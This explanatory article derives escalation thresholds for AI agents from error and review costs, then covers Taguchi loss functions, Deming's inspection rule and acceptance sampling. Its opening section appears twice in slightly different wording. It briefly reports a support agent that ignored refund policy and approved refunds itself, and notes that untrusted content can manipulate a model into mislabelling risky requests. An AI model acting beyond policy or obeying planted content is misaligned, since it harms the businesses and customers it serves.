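# Setting AI agent escalation thresholds from explicit loss functions

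## What does an AI agent decide when it escalates?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a user, choosing its own steps and using tools such as databases, email and payment systems. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval in customer service as a typical job for an agent, because the decision involves judgement and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and either issues the refund or declines it.

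At that last step, the agent can instead pass the case to a reviewer. The reviewer is usually a member of staff, but it can also be a larger and more expensive model, an arrangement Shaikh (2026) analysed in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. Engineers call the handover escalation, and machine-learning researchers often call it deferral. Agents commonly use an escalation threshold, escalating when their confidence in the proposed action falls below a set number. One can choose that number by feel or calculate it from the costs of mistakes and reviews, much as factories have long calculated tolerances and inspection rules.

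DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every action an agent takes is implicitly a choice to act rather than escalate, since an agent that makes a tool call, sends a reply or commits a change has gone ahead without asking. So even an agent that never asks has an escalation threshold, which is zero. Such agents do cause trouble. The Korean news outlet Digital Today relayed an account by Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself.

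### The break-even rule

A loss function assigns a cost to every outcome of a decision. For a single choice between acting and escalating, the simplest loss function has two costs. The error cost, c_e, is the loss when a wrong action takes effect. The review cost, c_r, is the full cost of one escalation, including the reviewer's time, the delay to the customer and the interruption to other work.

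| | Proposed action is right | Proposed action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 0 | c_e |
| Agent escalates | c_r | c_r |

When the agent chooses, nobody knows which column applies, but the agent may have p, the probability that its proposed action is right. With p, it can compare the two rows by expected loss, which is the average of the losses in a row, weighted by their probabilities.

The estimate of p normally comes from the agent's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that the model reports or that other software computes from its output. How far this number can be trusted depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the agent is actually right. If an agent is well calibrated, 90% of the actions to which it gives 90% confidence are right. An agent can be well calibrated without being very accurate. For example, an agent that is right 70% of the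 time and reports 0.70 for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

The rule then takes a few lines of algebra:

- Acting costs p × 0 + (1 − p) × c_e on average, which is (1 − p)c_e.
- Escalating costs c_r, whether or not the agent was right.
- Escalating is therefore cheaper when c_r < (1 − p)c_e.
- Dividing both sides by c_e gives c_r/c_e < 1 − p.
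- Rearranging gives p < 1 − c_r/c_e.

The escalation threshold is 1 − c_r/c_e. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both does not change the threshold. The ratio c_r/c_e is often easier to think about, since it is the largest error probability at which acting alone is no worse than escalating. If a review costs a tenth of what an error costs, the agent can act with up to a 10% chance of being wrong.

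DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju state as a theorem that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost for a calibrated agent. In their experiments, language models differed widely in the thresholds they applied. Rezvanjoo (2026), in *The Threshold Is a Price, Not a Percentage*, derives the same threshold for working engineers and traces it to a rule for rejecting doubtful cases that Chow published in 1970. According to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, there is in theory no need to tune a classifier's threshold by trial and error if the model is calibrated and there is enough representative data.

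The same algebra can be used in reverse to audit an existing threshold. A threshold t makes sense only if an error costs 1/(1 − t) times as much as a review. A threshold of 0.75 implies that errors cost four times as much as reviews, 0.90 implies ten times, and 0.99 implies a hundred. A threshold of zero, at which the agent never escalates, implies that no error costs more than a review, which few managers would accept for refunds.

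### A support agent with two tasks

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent that decides refunds and also makes changes to customers' accounts, such as replacing the email address on file. A review costs $5. A wrong refund costs $50. A wrong account change costs $2,000, because it may hand the account to a thief. The thresholds are

- refunds: 1 − 5/50 = 0.90
- account changes: 1 − 5/2,000 = 0.9975

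The agent may act on a refund with a one in ten chance of error, and on an account change with a one in 400 chance.

Suppose the company sets a single cutoff of 0.90 for both refunds and account changes. That cutoff is right for refunds but too low for account changes. On an account change with p = 0.95, the agent goes ahead at an expected loss of 0.05 × $2,000 = $100, when a review would have cost $5. Even at p = 0.99, the expected loss is $20.

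The total damage depends on how often such cases occur. Suppose each task has 1,000 cases, and p is 0.999 in 600 of them, 0.98 in 300, and 0.80 in 100. The expected costs under different rules are as follows.

| Rule | 1,000 refunds | 1,000 account changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | $1,330 | $53,200 | $54,530 |
| Always escalate | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| One cutoff of 0.90 | $830 | $13,700 | $14,530 |
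| One cutoff of 0.9975 | $2,030 | $3,200 | $5,230 |
| A threshold for each task | $830 | $3,200 | $4,030 |

The single cutoff of 0.90 costs $10,500 more than separate thresholds, all of it from the 300 account changes at p = 0.98. It even costs more than sending everything to a person. The single cutoff of 0.9975 costs only $1,200 more than separate thresholds. In general, a needless escalation wastes at most the review cost, here $5, while a missed one can lose nearly the whole error cost. A company that wants a single cutoff should therefore base it on the task with the most expensive errors.

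Where mistakes cost little, too high a cutoff still wastes money. In Rezvanjoo's example of a routine refund, an error costs £15 and a review costs £4, so the threshold is about 0.73. With a fixed cutoff of 0.90, an agent that is 85% sure would spend £4 of a specialist's time to avoid £2.25 of expected loss. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads figures from financial documents, reaches the same conclusion about its own field.

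## What does an AI agent decide when it escalates?

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a user, choosing its own steps and using tools such as databases, email and payment systems. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval in customer service as a typical job for an agent, because it involves judgement and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and then issues or declines the refund.

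At that last step, the agent can instead pass the case to a reviewer. The reviewer is usually a member of staff, but it can also be a larger and more expensive model, an arrangement that *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analysed. Engineers call the handover escalation, and machine-learning researchers often call it deferral. A common rule is an escalation threshold, under which the agent escalates when the probability that its proposed action is right falls below a set number. A company can pick that number by intuition or calculate it from what mistakes and reviews cost, much as factories have long calculated tolerances and inspection rules.

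DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent implicitly decides whether to escalate every time it acts, since making a tool call, sending a reply or committing a change means going ahead without asking. An agent that never asks therefore has an escalation threshold of zero. Such agents can cause trouble. The Korean news outlet Digital Today relayed an account by Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself.

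### The break-even rule

A loss function assigns a cost to every possible outcome of a decision. The simplest one for a single choice between acting and escalating has two costs. The error cost, c_e, is the loss when a wrong action takes effect. The review cost, c_r, is the full cost of one escalation, including the reviewer's time, the delay to the customer and the interruption to other work.

| | Proposed action is right | Proposed action is wrong |
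|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 0 | c_e |
| Agent escalates | c_r | c_r |

When the agent has to choose, nobody knows which column applies. The agent may have an estimate of p, the probability that its proposed action is right. That estimate is enough to compare the two rows by expected loss, which is the average of each row's possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.

The estimate normally comes from the agent's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that the model reports or that other software computes from its output. How far the number can be trusted depends on its calibration, which is how closely it matches the frequency with which the agent is right. A well-calibrated agent is right on 90% of the actions to which it gives 90% confidence. It can still be wrong often. An agent that is right 70% of the time and gives every case a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but its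 confidence doesn't help separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

The rule then takes a few lines of algebra:

- Acting costs p × 0 + (1 − p) × c_e on average, which is (1 − p)c_e.
- Escalating costs c_r, whether or not the agent was right.
- Escalating is therefore cheaper when c_r < (1 − p)c_e.
- Dividing both sides by c_e gives c_r/c_e < 1 − p.
- Rearranging gives p < 1 − c_r/c_e.

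The escalation threshold is 1 − c_r/c_e. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both doesn't change it. The ratio c_r/c_e is often easier to think about, since it is the largest error probability at which the agent should act alone. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the agent can act alone with up to a 10% chance of being wrong.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju state the same result as a theorem: for a calibrated agent, this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. In their experiments, language models differed widely in the thresholds they applied. *The Threshold Is a Price, Not a Percentage* (Rezvanjoo, 2026) derives the result for working engineers and traces it to a rejection rule that Chow published in 1970. A related point about classifiers appears in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for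 the machine-learning library scikit-learn. With a calibrated model and enough representative data, the threshold in theory needs no tuning.

The same algebra also helps in auditing a threshold that somebody has already chosen. A threshold t makes sense only if an error costs 1/(1 − t) times as much as a review. A threshold of 0.75 implies that errors cost four times as much as reviews, 0.90 implies ten times, and 0.99 implies a hundred. A threshold of zero, at which the agent never escalates, implies that no error costs more than a review, which few managers would accept for refunds.

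### A support agent with two tasks

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent that decides refunds and also makes changes to customers' accounts, such as replacing the email address on file. A review costs $5. A wrong refund costs $50. A wrong account change costs $2,000, because it may hand the account to a thief. The thresholds are:

- refunds: 1 − 5/50 = 0.90
- account changes: 1 − 5/2,000 = 0.9975

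The agent may act on a refund when the chance of error is one in ten, and on an account change when the chance is one in 400.

If the company sets a single cutoff of 0.90 for both refunds and account changes, the agent handles refunds correctly but goes ahead with some account changes it should escalate. At p = 0.95, going ahead with an account change has an expected loss of 0.05 × $2,000 = $100, while a review costs $5. Even at p = 0.99, the expected loss is $20.

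The total damage depends on how often such cases occur. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of each task, and p is 0.999 in 600 of them, 0.98 in 300 and 0.80 in 100. The expected costs are then as follows.

| Rule | 1,000 refunds | 1,000 account changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | $1,330 | $53,200 | $54,530 |
| Always escalate | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| One cutoff of 0.90 | $830 | $13,700 | $14,530 |
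| One cutoff of 0.9975 | $2,030 | $3,200 | $5,230 |
| A threshold for each task | $830 | $3,200 | $4,030 |

The single cutoff of 0.90 costs $10,500 more than separate thresholds, all of it from the 300 account changes at p = 0.98. It even costs more than sending every case to a person. The single cutoff of 0.9975 costs only $1,200 more than separate thresholds. A needless escalation wastes at most the review cost, here $5, while a missed one can lose nearly the whole error cost. A company that wants a single cutoff should therefore lean towards the one for the task with the most expensive errors, unless cases with cheap errors vastly outnumber those with expensive ones (in this example, the ratio would have to be about nine to one).

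Setting the cutoff too high still wastes money on unnecessary reviews. In Rezvanjoo's example of a routine refund, an error costs £15 and a review costs £4, so the threshold is about 0.73. With a fixed cutoff of 0.90, an agent that is 85% sure would spend £4 of a specialist's time to avoid £2.25 of expected loss. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that extracts data from financial documents, likewise concludes that no single confidence threshold is optimal in general when the consequences of error differ from field to field.

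Part of the saving comes from having a separate p for each case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses averages instead. Its simplest rule is to review every action if the expected harm of an unreviewed one exceeds the review cost, and otherwise to review none. In the example above, the average error probability is 2.66%, so the expected harm is $1.33 for a refund and $53.20 for an account change. Under this rule, the company would review no refunds and all account changes, for a total of $6,330. Confidence scores for individual cases reduce this to $4,030, if the scores are sound.

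### What the rule takes for granted

The rule requires both costs, matched to the right kind of case. Rezvanjoo points out that a refund request may be an account thief's first move. Suppose p is 0.95 for a refund, and the 5% chance of error consists of a 4% chance of an ordinary mistake costing $50 and a 1% chance of a fraud costing $2,000. The expected loss from acting is 0.04 × $50 + 0.01 × $2,000 = $22, which is more than the cost of escalating, so the agent should escalate even though 0.95 is above the refund threshold. Rezvanjoo advises pricing doubtful tickets as the worst plausible class, which is stricter than expected loss requires. A company that did this with every refund that might be fraudulent would be back at a threshold of 0.9975 for refunds. Weighting the costs by probability is better where someone can estimate the probabilities.

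The rule also assumes that the agent is well calibrated, because it uses the agent's stated confidence as p, the probability that the agent is right. Rezvanjoo notes that if an agent states 0.95 but is right only 70% of the time, the expected error cost is six times the calculated figure. On a refund, that is $15 instead of $2.50, and the agent acts when it should have asked.

The lower row of the loss table has c_r in both columns, which assumes that the reviewer is always right. Shaikh and the document-recognition paper both drop this assumption. If a reviewer who decides the case afresh is right with probability q, the threshold for a final decision becomes q − c_r/c_e, which reduces to the basic rule when q = 1. The threshold is lower for less reliable reviewers because escalating to them reduces the expected loss by less.

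The rule also treats each decision as separate, but agents often take many steps, and an unreviewed mistake can affect later ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this by making the harm per action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In its worked example, the harm before accounting for this spread is only a third of the review cost, so the simple comparison would favor reviewing nothing. When the spread is included, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

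### How companies set thresholds now

According to Rezvanjoo, most agent configurations have a line that sets a fixed threshold of 0.90. A Microsoft training module about a fictional retailer uses a confidence threshold of 0.75 and also requires a person to approve any action above $200, so a $350 return exception goes to a person even at 0.91 confidence. The module also advises developers to calibrate confidence scores against actual accuracy, which is sound.

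Separate gates on confidence and amount are still a poor substitute for expected loss, which is the probability of a wrong approval multiplied by its cost. Assume that a wrong approval loses the full amount and a review costs $5. A $199 request at 0.76 confidence passes both gates with an expected loss of about $48. A $210 request at 0.99 confidence goes to a reviewer, even though its expected loss of $2.10 is less than the cost of the review.

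Many developers add triggers to the cutoff or use triggers alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a rule for escalating when confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. OpenAI's guide recommends human intervention when an agent exceeds a limit on retries or is about to take a high-risk action, such as issuing a large refund, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". It does not specify what counts as a large refund or how much confidence is enough. Singapore's IMDA, the government body for infocomm and media, asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* lists strong frustration or anger, and a customer stuck in a repetitive loop, as triggers for Fin, a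 commercial support agent.

These lists reflect costs implicitly. "Irreversible" roughly stands for a high c_e, and a customer's anger presumably signals that something has already gone wrong. But such a trigger fires at every value of p, so it acts like a threshold of 1. The break-even rule never yields a threshold of exactly 1 if reviews cost anything and errors cost a finite amount. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts actions into risk tiers, with read-only operations at the bottom and financial transactions near the top. Taken literally, it would send every refund in the running example to a person, which would cost $5,000 per thousand refunds instead of $830.

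AWS wants the final risk decision to come from fixed, deterministic rules, for a reason the algebra leaves out. Untrusted content can manipulate a language model that reads it, so an attacker could get a dangerous request marked as low-risk. The same attack would work on a confidence score. The argument seems strongest for actions like the account change, where someone has a motive to deceive.

Coding agents have relied heavily on permission prompts, which ask the user to approve an action before it runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write allow, ask and deny rules that determine which tools need a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. If the 3% that users reject were exactly the bad actions, prompting for every action would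 reduce total loss only if the average bad action caused more than about 33 times the loss of a prompt. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the prompts, by default on several plans, with a classifier that blocks actions it rates as dangerous. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, but the announcement doesn't derive these thresholds from any stated loss.

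Quality engineering may offer a better approach because manufacturers have long faced a similar decision. A factory can ship a part and risk the cost of a defect reaching a customer, or it can pay to check the part first. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi derived tolerances from the loss that a deviation causes, and the American statistician W. Edwards Deming compared the cost of inspecting a part with the cost of letting a defective one through. Both started with the costs and derived the limit from them, whereas most agent configurations start with the limit. However, an agent deciding on a refund has only an estimate of p, while a factory can measure a part's dimensions with a gauge.

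## How does quality engineering turn losses into tolerances and inspection rules?

An engineering drawing usually gives a target for each property of a part, with a limit on either side. A 5-ohm resistor, for example, might have limits of 4.90 and 5.10 ohms. On the traditional pass/fail view, a resistor within the limits causes no loss, and any resistor outside them causes the same loss, however far outside it is. The best-known wording of this view is the quality consultant Philip Crosby's definition of quality as conformance to requirements.

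Few products lose all their value at a specification limit. In *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues compare a resistor at 5.099 ohms, which passes, with one at 5.101, which fails, though their quality can hardly differ. Hard limits can also encourage bad habits. Bill McNeese, who wrote SPC for Excel's *Taguchi Loss Function* (2026), was chief chemist at a manufacturing plant in the early 1980s. When a sample there fell outside its limits, the staff tested a second one, and if it passed, they attributed the first result to laboratory error.

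### A loss that starts at the target

Taguchi measured quality by the loss that a product causes to society after it leaves the factory. That loss can include repairs, warranty claims, the customer's lost time and damage to the environment. It is zero when the product is exactly on target, and it grows with the square of the deviation:

L(y) = k(y − m)²

Here y is the measured value, m is the target, and k is a constant that converts squared units into money. A product twice as far from its target causes four times the loss.

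Joseph (2015), in *Quality Loss Functions for Nonnegative Variables and Their Applications*, notes that a Taylor series can justify a squared loss. The series rewrites a smooth curve as a constant plus terms in (y − m), (y − m)², (y − m)³ and so on, where y is the measured value and m is the target. If the true loss is zero at the target, the constant is zero. If the loss is also lowest there, the curve is flat at that point and the (y − m) term vanishes too. The squared term is then normally the largest one left for small deviations, whatever the shape of the rest of the curve. The approximation may not hold far from the target, and the justification fails if the loss has a sharp corner at the target.

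Engineers can calculate k from a single known loss. They usually use the loss at the customer's limit because customers complain about products there, so more is known about losses at that point than anywhere else, as Maghsoodloo and colleagues observe. If the limit is a distance Δ_c from the target and the loss there is A_c, then k = A_c/Δ_c². For the resistor, a loss of $0.30 at a deviation of 0.10 ohms gives k = $30 per square ohm.

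Course notes from Auburn University use the output voltage of a television set as an example. The target is 115 volts, the customer's limits are 20 volts either side, and a set at either limit causes a loss of $150, so k = 150/20² = 0.375. A set at 121 volts causes a loss of $13.50, and one at 131 volts causes a loss of $96, although both are inside the limits.

The notes then compare samples from two manufacturers, which the pass/fail view and the quadratic loss rank in opposite orders. The first manufacturer has two sets out of ten outside the limits, for an average pass/fail loss of $30 a set. The second has one out of twelve, or $12.50 a set. But most of the second manufacturer's sets lie close to one limit or the other, so its quadratic loss is $99.31 a set, compared with $48.79 for the first.

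The average quadratic loss for a whole process is k[σ² + (μ − m)²], where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the output. A factory can therefore reduce its losses by moving the mean towards the target, m, or by making its output more consistent.

Some properties have a target at an extreme instead of in the middle. Braking distance should be as short as possible, so its target is zero and the loss is ky². Cable strength should be as high as possible, and Taguchi used the loss k/y² for such cases.

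### The factory's own tolerance

The customer's limits mark the point where a deviation causes a certain loss. They don't show when the factory should correct a set before shipping it. In the television example, a worker can bring the voltage back to target by changing a resistor, at a cost of $6. Correction is worthwhile only if it costs less than the loss it prevents. Writing A_f for the cost of correction:

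- The factory should correct a unit if k(y − m)² > A_f.
- Substituting k = A_c/Δ_c² gives (y − m)² > Δ_c² × A_f/A_c.
- Taking the square root gives |y − m| > Δ_c√(A_f/A_c).

The factory's tolerance is therefore the customer's limit multiplied by the square root of the cost ratio. For the televisions, this is 20 × √(6/150) = 4 volts. The factory should ship sets between 111 and 119 volts as they are and adjust the rest, even though the customer's limits run from 95 to 135 volts.

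The figures below show how much the tolerance matters. They give the average cost per set for the two samples under different rules, including adjustments and any remaining quadratic loss, and assume that an adjustment always brings the set to exactly 115 volts.

| Rule | First manufacturer | Second manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust no sets | $48.79 | $99.31 |
| Adjust sets more than 20 volts off | $15.30 | $84.69 |
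| Adjust sets more than 4 volts off | $4.46 | $5.53 |
| Adjust every set | $6.00 | $6.00 |

Adjusting only the sets outside the customer's limits barely helps the second manufacturer, because just one of its sets is outside them. Adjusting every set costs slightly more than following the best rule.

Joseph describes screening as a change to the loss function, because it replaces the loss outside the limits with a fixed cost of rejection or rework. In the television example, this caps the loss per set at $6. Most quality work instead changes the distribution of the output, by making it more consistent or moving it closer to the target.

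Because the formula takes a square root, errors in the estimates change the tolerance only moderately. If the true loss at the customer's limit is four times the estimate, the correct tolerance is half as wide, and if the true cost of correction is four times the estimate, it is twice as wide.

### Losses that differ by direction

Many products do more harm when they miss the target on one side than on the other. Joseph's examples include the neck size of a shirt, the amount of drink in a bottle and the dose of a drug. In machining, cutting away too much material may ruin a part, while cutting too little only means cutting again. Chen, Chou and Huang quote the machining example in *Determining the Optimum Process Mean Under Quality Loss Function*. It comes from the statistician Dan Trietsch, who concluded that the loss function need not be symmetric or even quadratic.

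The usual remedy is to give each side its own constant:

- L(y) = k₁(y − m)² when y is at or below the target, with k₁ = A₁/Δ₁²
- L(y) = k₂(y − m)² when y is above the target, with k₂ = A₂/Δ₂²

A₁ and A₂ are the losses at the lower and upper limits, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the distances to those limits. Suppose a television running 20 volts too high causes a loss of $600 instead of $150, perhaps because the extra voltage damages other components. Then k₂ = 600/400 = 1.5, and the upper tolerance is √(6/1.5) = 2 volts. The lower tolerance stays at 4 volts because the losses on that side haven't changed. The factory now ships sets between 111 and 117 volts without adjustment.

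Asymmetric losses can also change the average a factory should aim for. Chen and colleagues discuss an example by Wen and Mergen (1999), in which a dimension has a target of 29.997 and limits of 29.995 and 29.999. A part above the upper limit costs 1.5, and a part below the lower limit costs 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.00173, the process varies too much to stay reliably within the limits. If only parts outside the limits cause losses, the cheapest setting for the average is 29.995, the lower limit. Half the parts then come out too small, but this costs less than letting a few more come out too large.

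### When inspection itself costs money

The tolerance of 4 volts assumes that the factory already knows each set's exact voltage, but testing costs money. Kapur and Wang (1987) included this cost when choosing limits for a factory that cannot improve its process for the time being and can only "truncate the distribution by inspection" (quoted by Chen and colleagues). *Deciding Optimal Specification Limits and Process Adjustments Under Quality Loss Function* (Kao, 2010) sets out the model, which chooses the limits that minimise the sum of expected quality loss, scrap cost and inspection cost per unit. The model also assumes that the process average lies midway between the limits.

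Narrow limits reduce the quality loss but increase scrap, and wide limits do the reverse. If the factory averages these costs over every unit it makes, the best limit is the point where shipping a unit costs as much as scrapping it. This is the same condition as before, with scrap in place of adjustment. The cost of inspection affects whether the factory should inspect at all, but not where it should set the limits, because it pays that cost for every unit wherever they are.

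Suppose that the televisions' voltages follow a bell curve averaging 115 volts, and that the loss is again $150 at both limits. In a factory where the standard deviation is 10 volts, measuring every set and adjusting those more than 4 volts from 115 saves about $33 a set, before the cost of measuring. In a factory where it is 2 volts, the same procedure saves about 12 cents a set. A $1 test is therefore worth doing only in the first factory, even though the tolerance is 4 volts in both.

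Kao does not treat the factory's process as fixed. In his example, a Taiwanese manufacturer makes 20-millimetre screws that are too short on average and vary too much for the buyer, a motor manufacturer. The cheapest plan that meets the buyer's requirements costs 4.31 per screw. Of this, 3.89 is spent on improving the average and consistency of the screws the machines produce, which inspection alone would not change.

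### How much depends on the shape of the curve

Kapur and Wang used Taguchi's quadratic loss. Chen (2005), in *A Note on the Appropriateness of Taguchi's Loss Function*, reworked their problem using an asymmetric linear loss. Under this loss, each extra unit of deviation adds a fixed amount, which differs depending on the side of the target. The optimal values differed greatly from Kapur and Wang's.

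In the television example, a linear loss that reaches $150 at a deviation of 20 volts rises by $7.50 a volt, so it equals the $6 cost of adjustment at only 0.8 volts. If the loss is proportional to the deviation raised to the power a, the factory's tolerance is Δ_c(A_f/A_c)^(1/a), where Δ_c is the customer's limit, A_f is the cost of adjustment and A_c is the loss at the customer's limit. Each curve below has a loss of $150 at that limit, or just beyond it in the pass/fail case.

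| Shape of the loss | Loss at 4 volts off | Loss at 10 volts off | Factory tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a = 1) | $30.00 | $75.00 | ±0.8 volts |
| Quadratic (a = 2) | $6.00 | $37.50 | ±4 volts |
| Cubic (a = 3) | $1.20 | $18.75 | ±6.8 volts |
| Pass/fail | $0 | $0 | ±20 volts |

One known loss gives only one point on the loss curve, so the engineer has to assume the curve's shape. Here, the choice of shape affects the tolerance more than a sizeable error in the estimated loss would. Switching from a quadratic loss to a linear one makes the tolerance five times narrower. With a quadratic loss, the $150 estimate would have to rise to $3,750 to narrow the tolerance that much.

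Critics of the quadratic loss object that engineers often choose it by default. Levinson (2024), in *Understanding the Taguchi Loss Function*, calls it a one-size-fits-all model for cases where engineers have no probabilistic model of the property. He argues that it is too pessimistic when variation is low and may lead to excessive costs. If a television works perfectly anywhere within 10 volts of its target, a factory with a tolerance of 4 volts will spend $6 each adjusting many sets that don't need it.

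Joseph instead objects that k has no physical meaning, so engineers usually guess the loss at some value and calculate k from it. He proposes a loss function for quantities that cannot be negative, and applies it to the protective coating on a circuit board. A thicker coating uses more ink, and a thinner one makes the board less reliable. With ink at $100 a litre and a board of 500 square centimetres, each extra micron costs half a cent. If the target is 15 microns, the loss for a coating y microns thick is 0.005(y − 15)²/y dollars. A coating 5 microns too thin then costs 1.25 cents, twice as much as one 5 microns too thick. Engineers need to estimate only the price of the ink and a reasonable target. Joseph admits that he chose this form mainly for its mathematical simplicity, so the true loss could differ.

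Defenders of the quadratic loss can reply that it needs only one data point, which is often all a factory has. Kros and Mastrangelo (1998), who studied alternatives, describe it as the function that engineers typically use. It also captures losses that pass/fail limits ignore. Rip Stauffer, who worked at Ford in the 1970s, described one such loss in a reply to Levinson's article. His team built a subassembly from parts that were all within their limits but fit together as loosely as those limits allowed. It sounded like "a washing machine full of bolts" and seized up after about 40 seconds. Because the team chose the worst combination on purpose, the example is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, but it does show that parts within their limits can cause a loss.

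That is a good argument against a loss of zero inside the limits, but a much weaker one for a quadratic loss. SPC for Excel concedes that most of the time nobody estimates k, and values the function mainly for its message that a process should run on target with little variation. This is reasonable advice for improving a process, but a factory that wants to derive a tolerance in volts also needs to check the curve, most simply against a second known loss. If sets 10 volts off target cost about $75 each, the quadratic curve is wrong and the tolerance should be much tighter.

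### Inspecting everything or nothing

Taguchi's method applies when the factory can measure how far a part is from its target. Often the factory knows only how many parts in a delivery tend to be defective, and has to decide whether to inspect them before use. Deming's all-or-none rule, explained in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), addresses this decision. Let f be the fraction of parts that are defective, c_i the cost of inspecting one part, and c_a the cost of accepting a defective one, including disassembling and repairing the finished product.

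- Inspecting every part costs c_i per part, plus the cost of replacing the defective ones.
- Inspecting nothing costs f × c_a per part, plus the same replacements, which the factory makes later.
- The replacements cancel, so inspection is cheaper when f > c_i/c_a.

Under Deming's rule, a factory inspects every part if the fraction defective is above c_i/c_a, and none if it is below. This ratio has the same form as c_r/c_e in the break-even rule for escalation, but Deming compared it with the average fraction defective in a stream of parts rather than a probability for each case.

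Deming gave an example of a company that bought integrated circuits for its televisions. Testing a circuit cost $0.30, and repairing a television with a bad one cost $30, so the break-even fraction was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, yet the company tested them all, wasting almost 30 cents a circuit, or nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In a second example, checking a department-store transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, above the break-even fraction of 0.05%, so the store was right to check every one.

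The rule depends on four assumptions:

- The factory is considering only one kind of part.
- It tests the final product before the product leaves.
- A product fails this test if the part is defective, and passes if the part is good.
- Replacement parts are available.

Without the final test, a defective part could reach a customer, and c_a would have to include the resulting harm. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but doubts that anyone can easily price an accepted defective. He thinks most of the cost is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. The rule also assumes perfect inspection, though real inspectors make mistakes.

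The supplier's process must also be in statistical control, meaning that its defect rate varies only by chance around a stable average. A company that inspects nothing under Deming's rule should still check enough parts to know that the process is still in control.

### Deming's case against sampling

Many companies inspect some parts rather than all or none. In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws a random sample from a delivery, or lot, and accepts the whole lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective parts. Otherwise the company returns the lot or inspects the rest of it. Deming considered this a waste of money and, according to Baudin, said it guaranteed that some customers would get defective products.

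The arithmetic supports him when the process is stable. If each part has the same independent chance f of being defective, and the company knows f, it learns nothing new about the remaining parts from a sample. If it inspects a share s of each lot, the cost per part, excluding replacements, is s × c_i + (1 − s) × f × c_a. This cost is linear in s, so it is lowest when the company inspects either no parts or all of them, unless f is exactly at break-even and every choice of s costs the same.

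The best-known parameter of a sampling plan is the acceptable quality limit, or AQL, which is the highest defect rate that the plan accepts 95% of the time. Many people mistake it for the highest defect rate that can get through. Suppose a plan tests five parts and accepts the lot if all five are good. Its AQL is 1%, because it accepts about 95% of lots with 1% defective, but it also accepts 59% of lots with 10% defective.

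Baudin shows that sampling adds little assurance when a supplier is very good. The factory he describes receives 1,000 parts a day and has found three defective parts in the last million. Without inspection, a new lot has a 99.6% chance of containing none. If the factory tests 260 parts and all are good, the chance rises to 99.7%. It has to test 760 to reach 99.9%. With the costs from the television circuit example, inspection at this defect rate would pay only if one bad part did at least $100,000 of damage.

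### When quality is erratic

The case against sampling weakens when some lots are much worse than others. Bayesian sampling plans account for this with a prior distribution, which describes how likely different defect rates are before anyone inspects the lot. In many fields a prior expresses somebody's opinion, but Easterling (1970) points out in *On the Use of Prior Distributions in Acceptance Sampling* that here it can describe real variation in quality from lot to lot. A company with good inspection records can use them to estimate the prior.

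In the 1960s, the Danish statistician Anders Hald compared the average costs of accepting every lot, rejecting every lot, and using the best sampling plan. His *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs* assumes that each lot comes from either a good process or a bad one. Accepting and rejecting a lot cost the same at the break-even defect rate. If both processes have defect rates below break-even, the cheapest policy is to accept everything without inspection, as under Deming's rule. Sampling can lower the average cost only if the good process is below break-even and the bad one above it, because only then could a sample's result change the right decision.

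Suppose the television circuits arrive in lots of 1,000. Nine lots in ten have a defect rate of 0.1%, and one in ten has a rate of 10%. The average is 1.09%, just above the break-even point of 1%. The company could test 30 circuits from each lot and test the rest only if it finds a defective one. The average costs, again leaving out replacements, are as follows.

| Policy | Average cost per lot |
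|---|---|
| Inspect nothing | $327 |
| Inspect everything | $300 |
| Test 30, then the rest if any are defective | about $82 |
| Know in advance which lots are bad | $57 |

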